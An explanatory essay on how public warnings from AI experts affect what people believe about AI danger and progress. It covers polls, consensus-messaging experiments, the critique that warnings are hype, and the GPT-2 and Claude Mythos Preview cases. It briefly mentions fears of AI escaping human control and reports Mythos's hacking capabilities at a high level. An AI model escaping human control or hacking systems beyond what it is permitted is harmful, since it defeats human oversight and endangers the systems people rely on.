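# How Visible Expert Worry Shapes Public Beliefs About AI Risk and AI Progress

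## What expert worry is and what it could tell people

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence signed by several hundred researchers, executives and public figures. The signatories think the whole world should give priority to reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity, as well as to dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

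The Center for AI Safety's statement is a prominent case of expert worry, meaning a public expression of serious concern about AI by people presented to the public as knowing the field, such as researchers, forecasters or company heads. Their knowledge of it varies. The Center sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as well as a member of Congress and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Expert worry also takes other forms, such as resignation posts, and Fortune (2026) compared the audiences of several. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about one million in two days, and later that year Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

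Taken literally, the 22-word statement carries little information. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90. It also gives no date and no forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within five years has an obvious reason to sign, but so does one who expects them in fifty, if the preparations will take decades. Any conclusion about the speed of AI progress is therefore the reader's own inference, though it may be a fair one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so alarm from inside a lab can reflect progress that outsiders cannot yet observe.

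Hinton's own warning that same month gave people a shortened forecast and a probability, neither of which was in the statement. He left Google so that he could speak freely, and Fortune recounts that he told the *New York Times* he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He also put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent.

### Danger, speed and their neighbors

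A danger belief is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause serious or catastrophic harm. The extreme case is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A speed belief concerns progress: how capable the person thinks AI is, and how soon they expect it to match or pass humans. (A forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability is a timeline.)

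How dangerous people think AI is doesn't always match how fast they think it is advancing. One person may expect AI to outperform every doctor within five years and look forward to it. Another may think today's systems are overrated and fear them for that reason, because hospitals and courts will trust them with decisions they get wrong. So a warning might make people think AI is more dangerous without changing how fast they think it is advancing, or the reverse.

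Neither is easy to measure, because the answers depend heavily on the question. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) reports a poll of about 2,400 American adults, conducted for the research organization Rethink Priorities a few days after the statement came out. Respondents gave a median answer of 15 and a mean of 26 when asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1. An earlier survey by the same researchers offered verbal options instead, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans thought extinction "not at all likely". Public opinion can hardly have moved that far in so short a time. Presumably many people who would choose "not at all likely" from a list will write 5 or 10 when asked for a number.

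Answers about speed are at least as hard to interpret. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals humans in all areas, in two years, while respondents to other surveys have put it more than twenty years away. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) also concerns pace, but it records a judgment rather than a forecast. A person can expect human-level AI in 2060 and still think companies are moving faster than the law. For all these reasons, a difference between two groups who answered the same question is more informative than the level in any single poll.

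Beliefs also differ from worry, which is a feeling. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 59 percent agreed with the 2023 statement, yet 68 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, whatever they believe about it. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters gave the first answer but not the second, so only about 2 percent gave both. Little had changed by the November midterms, when respondents to another survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

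People can support AI policies without being very worried about AI, and they can become more worried without changing their policy views. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 13 percent therefore backed the standards without saying they were even somewhat concerned about survival. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts of AI taking over jobs. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation, so finding no change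 in policy support does not show that beliefs stayed the same.

### Cues, arguments and headlines

An expert cue is information about what experts think, without their reasons. The 2023 statement is almost entirely a cue, since readers learn from it who is concerned but not how AI might kill anybody. The Center for AI Safety did this deliberately, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. A cue can change people's minds only if they trust the experts, and how much trust experts have earned is a separate question. An argument is easier to check because listeners can weigh its reasons no matter who offers them.

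Headlines shorten expert statements and tend to add something to them. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the phrase "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that reducing the risk should be among the world's priorities, and a person can think so while believing that nuclear war is far more likely.

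Studies of warnings often combine arguments with the cue that an expert is worried. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and objections for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Because the audience heard the arguments from the head of a research institute on a Harvard stage, the study cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of who made them.

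The same problem appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its participants, all AI experts, each read one of four randomly assigned texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; an essay by the technologist Bill Joy on several dangerous technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction. If Russell's readers changed their minds, his reasoning, his reputation or both could be the cause. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, instead used headlines that offer very little reasoning. To separate the effects of reputation and reasoning, researchers would have to show some people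 only the experts' names, others the same experts' reasons without the names, and others both.

### How a survey experiment works

A poll measures what people believe, but not what caused them to believe it. If concern rises in the month after an open letter, the cause may have been the letter or a new chatbot released that month. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the message, so they can estimate its effect on beliefs.

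UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a typical study, by Menon and Zhang. In March 2024 the two researchers divided 2,440 American adults at random into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The control group saw no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and said which policies they supported. Random assignment made the groups similar on average in age, politics, earlier opinions about AI and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the texts.

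Researchers usually express that difference as an effect size, written d:

d = (average answer of those who saw the message − average answer of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

Suppose that estimates of the chance of extinction have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If readers of a warning average 20 percent and the control group averages 15, d is 5/25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a randomly chosen reader gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. At a d of 0.5, this rises to about 64 percent. Jamie E and David_Moss used the same measure to compare worry about AI in April and June 2023 and got 52 percent, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.07.

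Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. With n people in each of two groups, the margin of error on d is about 2√(2/n), which is 0.28 for groups of 100 and 0.12 for groups of 600. A study with 100 people in each group can therefore easily miss a real effect of 0.2.

Many researchers also ask their questions both before and after the message and measure how each person's answers changed. This helps most when a control group goes through the same routine. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned American participants to read one of five packets and questioned them before and after. Four packets explained AI neutrally, some in language that likens machines to people and some without it. The team compared how much these groups changed, which removes any effect that taking part had on everyone. The fifth packet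 collected articles about AI catastrophe, and the team compared its 97 readers only with their own earlier answers.

Those readers came to view AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their combined answers about AI replacing human work showed little or no change, and the data were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. The drop in their view of AI's social effect is reasonably reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The drop in confidence about testing is less reliable because the questions after the reading were different, and every participant got them in the same order, so the questions themselves may account for part of the drop. Kestin and Soares had no control group either, and they acknowledge that people who have just listened to a talk on extinction may feel some pressure to report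 more fear of it.

That pressure affects survey experiments as well. People who read an alarming text and are then asked how alarming AI is can guess what answer the researchers expect, and may give it. Respondents also read more carefully than they normally would. Hou and colleagues paid theirs $16.50 and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, whereas most people who see a warning in a news feed scroll past it. Respondents also answer within minutes of reading, so an effect that will fade in days looks the same as one that will last for years. All of this tends to make a warning look more powerful than it is.

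Other features of these experiments tend to make them understate the effect of warnings. A respondent usually sees one message once, while public warnings come from many people over years, and Hou and colleagues allow that language too weak to matter after one exposure might matter with repetition. After a post with 100 million views, many people in any control group also already know that some AI researchers are frightened, so the experiment can measure only the effect of one more warning.

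### Three views of what warnings do

Some people think that warnings inform the public about danger, and that people who learn how widely experts share the fear will raise their own estimates of the risk. In an interview quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the 2023 statement a "coming out" for industry leaders. Critics reply that warnings advertise AI's power and leave listeners impressed by the product. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, contend that warnings of extinction mostly fail to register because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect such an unfamiliar danger with their own lives.

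## The case that warnings teach people about danger

Most people can't check an argument about whether humans could lose control of future AI systems. The answer depends on how companies train these systems and how the training can fail, and researchers who work on the question full-time still disagree. Most people can't check the safety of a vaccine or a dam either, so they rely on the judgment of specialists. On this view, expert worry about AI is useful in the same way. If the danger were imaginary, fewer of the researchers who know the systems best would sign a warning about it, so people who hear that hundreds have signed one have some reason to think the danger is more likely than they had thought.

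The organizers of the 2023 statement also thought people were underestimating how many experts were worried. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes Hendrycks calling it a "very common misconception", even among AI researchers, that there were only a handful of "doomers", when many people would express concerns in private. A researcher who believes she is nearly alone has good reason to say nothing, and her silence helps convince her colleagues that they are alone too. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and a long list of names makes it easier for each person who signs. The organizers began with a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, before the text reached the big labs. They kept it to one sentence so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies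 could all sign.

However, Hendrycks was describing a misconception within the field, and the argument works only if the public shares it. People who already assume that most experts are frightened learn little from a list of experts who are.

### The gateway belief model

Psychologists have studied what happens when a message corrects a misconception like this, mostly with climate change. At least 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but in 2014 only 12 percent of Americans put the figure at 90 percent or higher. Consensus messaging means telling people what share of experts agree in order to change what they believe. To explain how it might work, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed a model with four steps:

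1. A person reads that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.
2. The person's perceived consensus (the share of experts they believe to agree) goes up.
3. They become more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more.
4. Because they believe and worry more, they give more support to public action.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because, in the model, the message affects beliefs and worry only by raising perceived consensus. For AI, the message would be that many researchers fear a catastrophe, and the belief that changes at the third step would be about how dangerous AI is.

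The team tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Everyone answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey, and in between most of them saw some version of the 97 percent message, such as a sentence or a pie chart, while a control group did not. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 percentage points. For every point of that increase, belief that the climate is changing rose by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, and belief that humans are the cause by 0.15. Multiplying along each path gives the rest:

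- belief in climate change: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points
- belief in human causes: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points
- worry, which depends on perceived consensus and on both beliefs: about 1.3 points
- support for action, which depends on worry and on both beliefs: about 0.5 points

So even if the model is right, correcting people's beliefs about expert opinion by 13 points makes them about half a point more supportive of action.

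Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalyzed the data and objected that the beliefs and policy support of people who saw the message did not differ significantly from those of the control group. He is right that the later steps have weaker support than the first. The researchers randomized who saw the message but could not randomize whose beliefs then changed, so someone who ended the survey more worried and more supportive of action may have had some other reason for both. But the study was too small to settle the matter. It had about a dozen conditions, so if they were of equal size, the control group had fewer than a hundred people, and no comparison with it could reliably detect an effect much below 0.2.

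### Why the effect shrinks

Larger studies have since found that the effect on beliefs is real but small. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by g = 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by g = 0.12. (Hedges' g is nearly the same as d, with a correction for small samples.) Results were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, which is some reason to expect the same pattern on other subjects. For climate change, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier meta-analyses that put the effect at 0.56 on perceived consensus and 0.09 to 0.12 on beliefs and worry.

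In their own experiment, Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people in 27 countries to the 97 percent message, a longer message or a control text. The table gives the effects of the 97 percent message. Its last column uses the comparison from the previous section, where 50 percent means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Chance that a random reader scores higher than a random member of the control group |
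|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

The message's effect on beliefs is between an eighth and a fifth of its effect on perceived consensus. If half the public believed something beforehand, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would raise that to about 54 percent. Even a shift this small may be worthwhile, because the message is a single sentence that is easy to repeat. But the data are compatible with the message having no effect on support for action.

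One possible explanation for the drop is that the first step is too easy, because respondents who are asked for the figure can repeat the 97 they read in the message without believing it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* presents evidence against this. The message still raised perceived consensus when the researchers assumed that every answer at or near 97 was repetition. People who answered exactly 97 also changed their own beliefs slightly more than those who gave another number, whereas people who were only repeating the figure should have changed them less.

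Most readers probably accept what they are told about the experts but already have other reasons for their own opinion. Many also start with strong beliefs that can't rise much further. In van der Linden and colleagues' study, respondents' average belief that the climate was changing was 73 out of 100 before they saw anything, and their average support for action was 75.

Rode, Remshard and colleagues are more optimistic about the last step. In *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), they fitted the whole model to nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the message raises support for action. This can be consistent with the 0.02 in the table, because they added up small effects along the chain while Većkalov and colleagues compared support directly between groups. Their finding also assumes that the later steps are causal, an assumption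 Kahan criticized. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from outside surveys. Research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, but that is too few people to measure a shift of 0.1 with any precision.

The longer message in the 27-country experiment is the closest of these to expert worry about AI. Besides the 97 percent figure, it told people that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Readers raised their estimate of how many experts saw a crisis (d = 0.23), but they were no more worried, and no more likely to see a crisis themselves, than people who had read only the 97 percent message. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that either there was little to correct, since people had already guessed 84 percent on average, or 88 percent leaves enough visible dissent to make the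 message unconvincing.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the effect depends on the size of the misconception, a message about AI could have a larger effect than the climate messages did, provided that the public greatly underestimates how many researchers are worried. If it depends on how much experts disagree, the message would have a smaller effect, because AI researchers are much further from agreement than climate scientists are.

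### Consensus messages about AI

At least one study has tested the gateway model on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus made people perceive more agreement among scientists, which strengthened their favorable beliefs about AI and their hope. These in turn raised support for AI research and willingness to spread awareness. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among people who were confident of it.

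The scientists in these messages agreed about the benefits of AI, so the experiments do not show how people would respond to agreement about its dangers. They do suggest that people will accept a report of expert agreement about AI and let it affect their opinions, which must be true for warnings to work. But a warning would have to work through worry, which may affect people differently from hope, because frightened readers might avoid the subject and hopeful readers have no reason to.

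In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This should not weaken warnings much, since people who already expect unintended consequences have little reason to doubt a scientist who warns of them. Distrust also did not block the message in the 27-country experiment, where people with less trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the scientific consensus more than others did because they had started lower. Political ideology predicts opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of climate scientists, so fewer people may have a partisan reason to resist warnings about AI.

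But the message can also fail by lowering people's opinion of the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, treats a consensus message as information about the scientists as well as about the climate. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd might learn that hundreds of researchers take it seriously and conclude that AI researchers are less sensible than she had thought.

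### What Americans thought of the 2023 statement

In Rethink Priorities' poll from early June 2023, Jamie E and David_Moss found that 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. When the question was about support instead, 58 percent supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it. Adults under 25 disagreed most, though a majority of them still supported it.

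These figures fit the view that the public listens to warnings, but they do not measure a warning's effect. Every respondent read the statement, so there was no control group, and many may have held the opinion for years. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited an earlier poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Worry about AI in daily life had barely changed since April. Jamie E and David_Moss also caution that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to carry it out.

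The reasons people gave for disagreeing show what a warning would have to overcome. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why. This time 31.2 percent disagreed. Of those, 36 percent thought other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Several took the statement to mean that AI was as bad as the other dangers it lists. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. A further 23.4 percent of those who disagreed, or about 7 percent of the whole sample, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them were still concerned about other harms.

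Another 21.6 percent of those who disagreed thought that AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Their objection was about the speed of AI progress. They could accept that a very powerful AI would be dangerous and still see no reason to act, because they thought it was decades away. Learning how many experts are afraid would not address that objection unless the experts also said when they expected such systems, which the 2023 statement did not. AI has improved a lot since these people answered, so this reason may be less common now.

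### The missing consensus

The main objection to applying the climate research to AI is that AI experts have no 97 percent consensus to report. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether experts agree as widely about existential risk from AI, one person replied that they do not. They argued that it is unclear who the experts are, because AI risk is not yet a field of study in the way that climate science is. Technical AI researchers may be the best choice, but they work on particular problems and have no special training in forecasting where the whole field will lead. The researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* disagree widely.

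The day after the 2023 statement appeared, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that other risks from AI were just as important and much more urgent. People who read both learned that some experts were worried and others thought the worry misplaced. In the gateway model, this should lower perceived consensus and weaken the effects that depend on it.

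People who think warnings inform the public can reply that their case doesn't require experts to be unanimous. Climate scientists agree about something that is already happening, whereas the AI statement concerns a catastrophe that may never happen, and people take precautions against possible catastrophes on much weaker agreement. If a third of the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, the city would close it without waiting for the rest to agree. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, accepts that experts may disagree about how probable different outcomes are but thinks they can still agree about some of the major risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, help researchers work toward a consensus and then communicate it to the public.

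The reply gets the listener's reasoning right, since a substantial minority of worried experts is a reason for concern. But the climate experiments can't show whether the public responds that way, because their participants were told that experts were nearly unanimous. A direct test would be to ask people what share of AI researchers they think are seriously worried, tell some of them the real figure, and then measure how dangerous they all think AI is. If most people guess too low, warnings could teach them that more experts are worried than they thought. If they guess about right or too high, the real figure could leave them no more worried than before, or even reassure them.

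## The case that warnings advertise AI's power

Critics who say that warnings about AI advertise its power also think the public listens to the warnings, but they expect people to come away impressed by the technology. When the 2023 statement appeared, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it "bluffing", though he also told the magazine that most signatories meant well.

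Ryan Calo, a law professor who specializes in AI, writes in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing". He argues that people who believe AI could end human existence will also believe that AI research matters enormously. A business owner who hears the warning may worry less about extinction than about competitors who already use AI, and a politician may worry that China will get ahead. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes that a few founders have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors' money, since anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that alarm is an easy way to get attention and lets a company present its own product as the safe one.

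Other critics think the companies' real audience is regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes instead, which makes the present harms of their products look small and makes the companies look like the only people who can control them. He notes that earlier American and European documents on AI risk, such as those from 2016 and 2021, never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the 2023 statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. The timing suggests that executives influenced politicians,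 but ChatGPT had also come out since the earlier documents, and it could have changed what politicians worried about on its own.

The idea is older than the 2023 statement. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism of technology that both needs and feeds the hype around it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the word to criticism of software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, until advocates turned attention to the harm such software was already doing. Anyone who warns that a program could manipulate a whole population has accepted its makers' claim that it works, even if they have nothing to sell.

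### Four claims in one

The charge that warnings are marketing combines four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. Warnings make AI seem more capable. A survey experiment that measured speed beliefs could test this.
2. The companies benefit. The evidence would be more investment, more customers or gentler rules than they would have had if nobody had warned.
3. The companies warn in order to get those benefits. Internal documents could show this. So could a pattern in which executives warn when they are raising money and stop when a warning would cost them something.
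4. Listeners end up misled. Here researchers would have to compare what people believe after a warning with what the AI systems can really do.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists supposed benefits of such warnings, including good publicity, influence over the rules, more investment, and less attention to copyright and surveillance. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increased hype or investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.) They are right that nobody has shown an effect, but annual funding totals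 could hardly reveal one, because the best-known warnings came within months of ChatGPT's release.

Motives are even harder to establish. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives secretly agreed on a strategy, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines company websites, statements by prominent tech figures and *New York Times* articles. It suggests that people who drive hype may not care whether what they say is true, a state between sincerity and deceit. That may fit some people in the study much better than others, since it covers Hinton and Bengio as well as Altman and Elon Musk.

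Ng describes how sincere people might come to exaggerate without planning to. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets attention or praise for it, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Ng concludes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he prefers to argue about the policies.

Two cases show how the four claims can come apart. In each, a company held back a new model because people might misuse it.

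### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use such models to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller model instead, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The original post, which ended with an invitation to apply for a job, also acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample.

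The press coverage was more dramatic than OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had not written that the model was "too dangerous", but the next day the *Independent* published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). Another article was titled "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing access to academics, and had supported its concerns with only a list of bullet points. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how dangerous GPT-2 was. Some AI researchers thought OpenAI had been sensible, while others called the announcement a publicity stunt. Whatever OpenAI had intended, the announcement "catapulted" it into the public eye, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

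OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell found that people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from a version half its size 6.72, so holding back the largest model achieved little. Another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model that November, the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and other researchers had already built copies.

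In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, though he credits it with teaching the company to release AI gradually. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later left OpenAI, objected when the company expressed a similar view in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. Both men could be right, since caution can be sensible with an untested model that later proves harmless. But readers who took the headlines literally were misled about GPT-2, partly by the newspapers and partly by OpenAI, which gave them no way to check.

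### Claude Mythos Preview

Three signers of the GPT-2 announcement later co-founded Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could fix the flaws before such abilities spread to attackers. The page that carried this warning also launched a product, offering these organizations up to $100 million in free use and stating what they would pay after that.

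Commentators immediately disagreed about it. The software developer Simon Willison thought restricting the model sounded necessary. The columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing on the war with Iran to tell *New York Times* readers about a "stunning advance". The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Friedman by asking whether the model was terrifying or just hype. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users recalled GPT-2.

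This time outsiders could check, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. No one was defending the simulated network, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

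Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence two months after the launch. It separated the model's ability to exploit known flaws from its ability to find new ones, which most coverage had treated as a single ability. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for them to look. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities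 were not just "hype".

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. On June 9 the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*.

The April warning almost certainly made Anthropic's product look powerful, as the critics say, but the product was powerful, so most of what people learned from the warning was true. Readers were right to conclude that AI had become much better at hacking, though probably wrong if they concluded that no earlier model could find serious flaws. The critics' case is stronger for GPT-2, which was less dangerous than feared.

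### Danger as a selling point

Newport's *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford publishing a glossy report about its concern that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls the AI companies' version of this "doom trolling". The comparison shows how odd it is to warn about a product and keep building it, but it also shows why the warning might help sell AI. Catching fire makes a truck worse, whereas Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was good at something customers want. Anthropic pointed out that the same abilities help both attackers and people who fix software.

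Warnings that AI could escape human control imply that it is defective, because it disobeys, but also that it is very capable, because it could outwit its makers. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) discusses an unsettling story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document on its training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the humans running the test, so the model seemed to act more independently than it had. The omission shows that a safety document can exaggerate what a model can do, though it doesn't prove that the company wanted to impress anyone. Writers and speakers then repeat the story without the missing details.

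### What the warnings cost

A sales motive cannot easily explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the signatories of the 2023 statement include academics, politicians and philanthropists who do not share the executives' interests, and that Hinton left Google so that he could speak. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is hard to read as promotion for the company. Critics can answer that they are accusing only executives. *Views on AI aren't binary* adds that academics and campaigners with good intentions may promote the companies' interests without meaning to.

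Warnings also carry risks for the companies. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone gives legislators a reason to restrict it and gives plaintiffs something to quote in court. Critics answer that executives want a particular kind of regulation. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks they hope to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies will write. Ng, who openly and strongly supports free models, says that companies training large models have pushed for burdens on competitors, including those that give their models away. Calo notes that Altman signed the 2023 statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome. The best evidence about motive would therefore be how a company responds to rules that would bind it as tightly as its rivals.

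Holding back a model also costs money, though the cost to Anthropic may have been modest. Its partners were to pay for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out, and the public got a similar model after two months.

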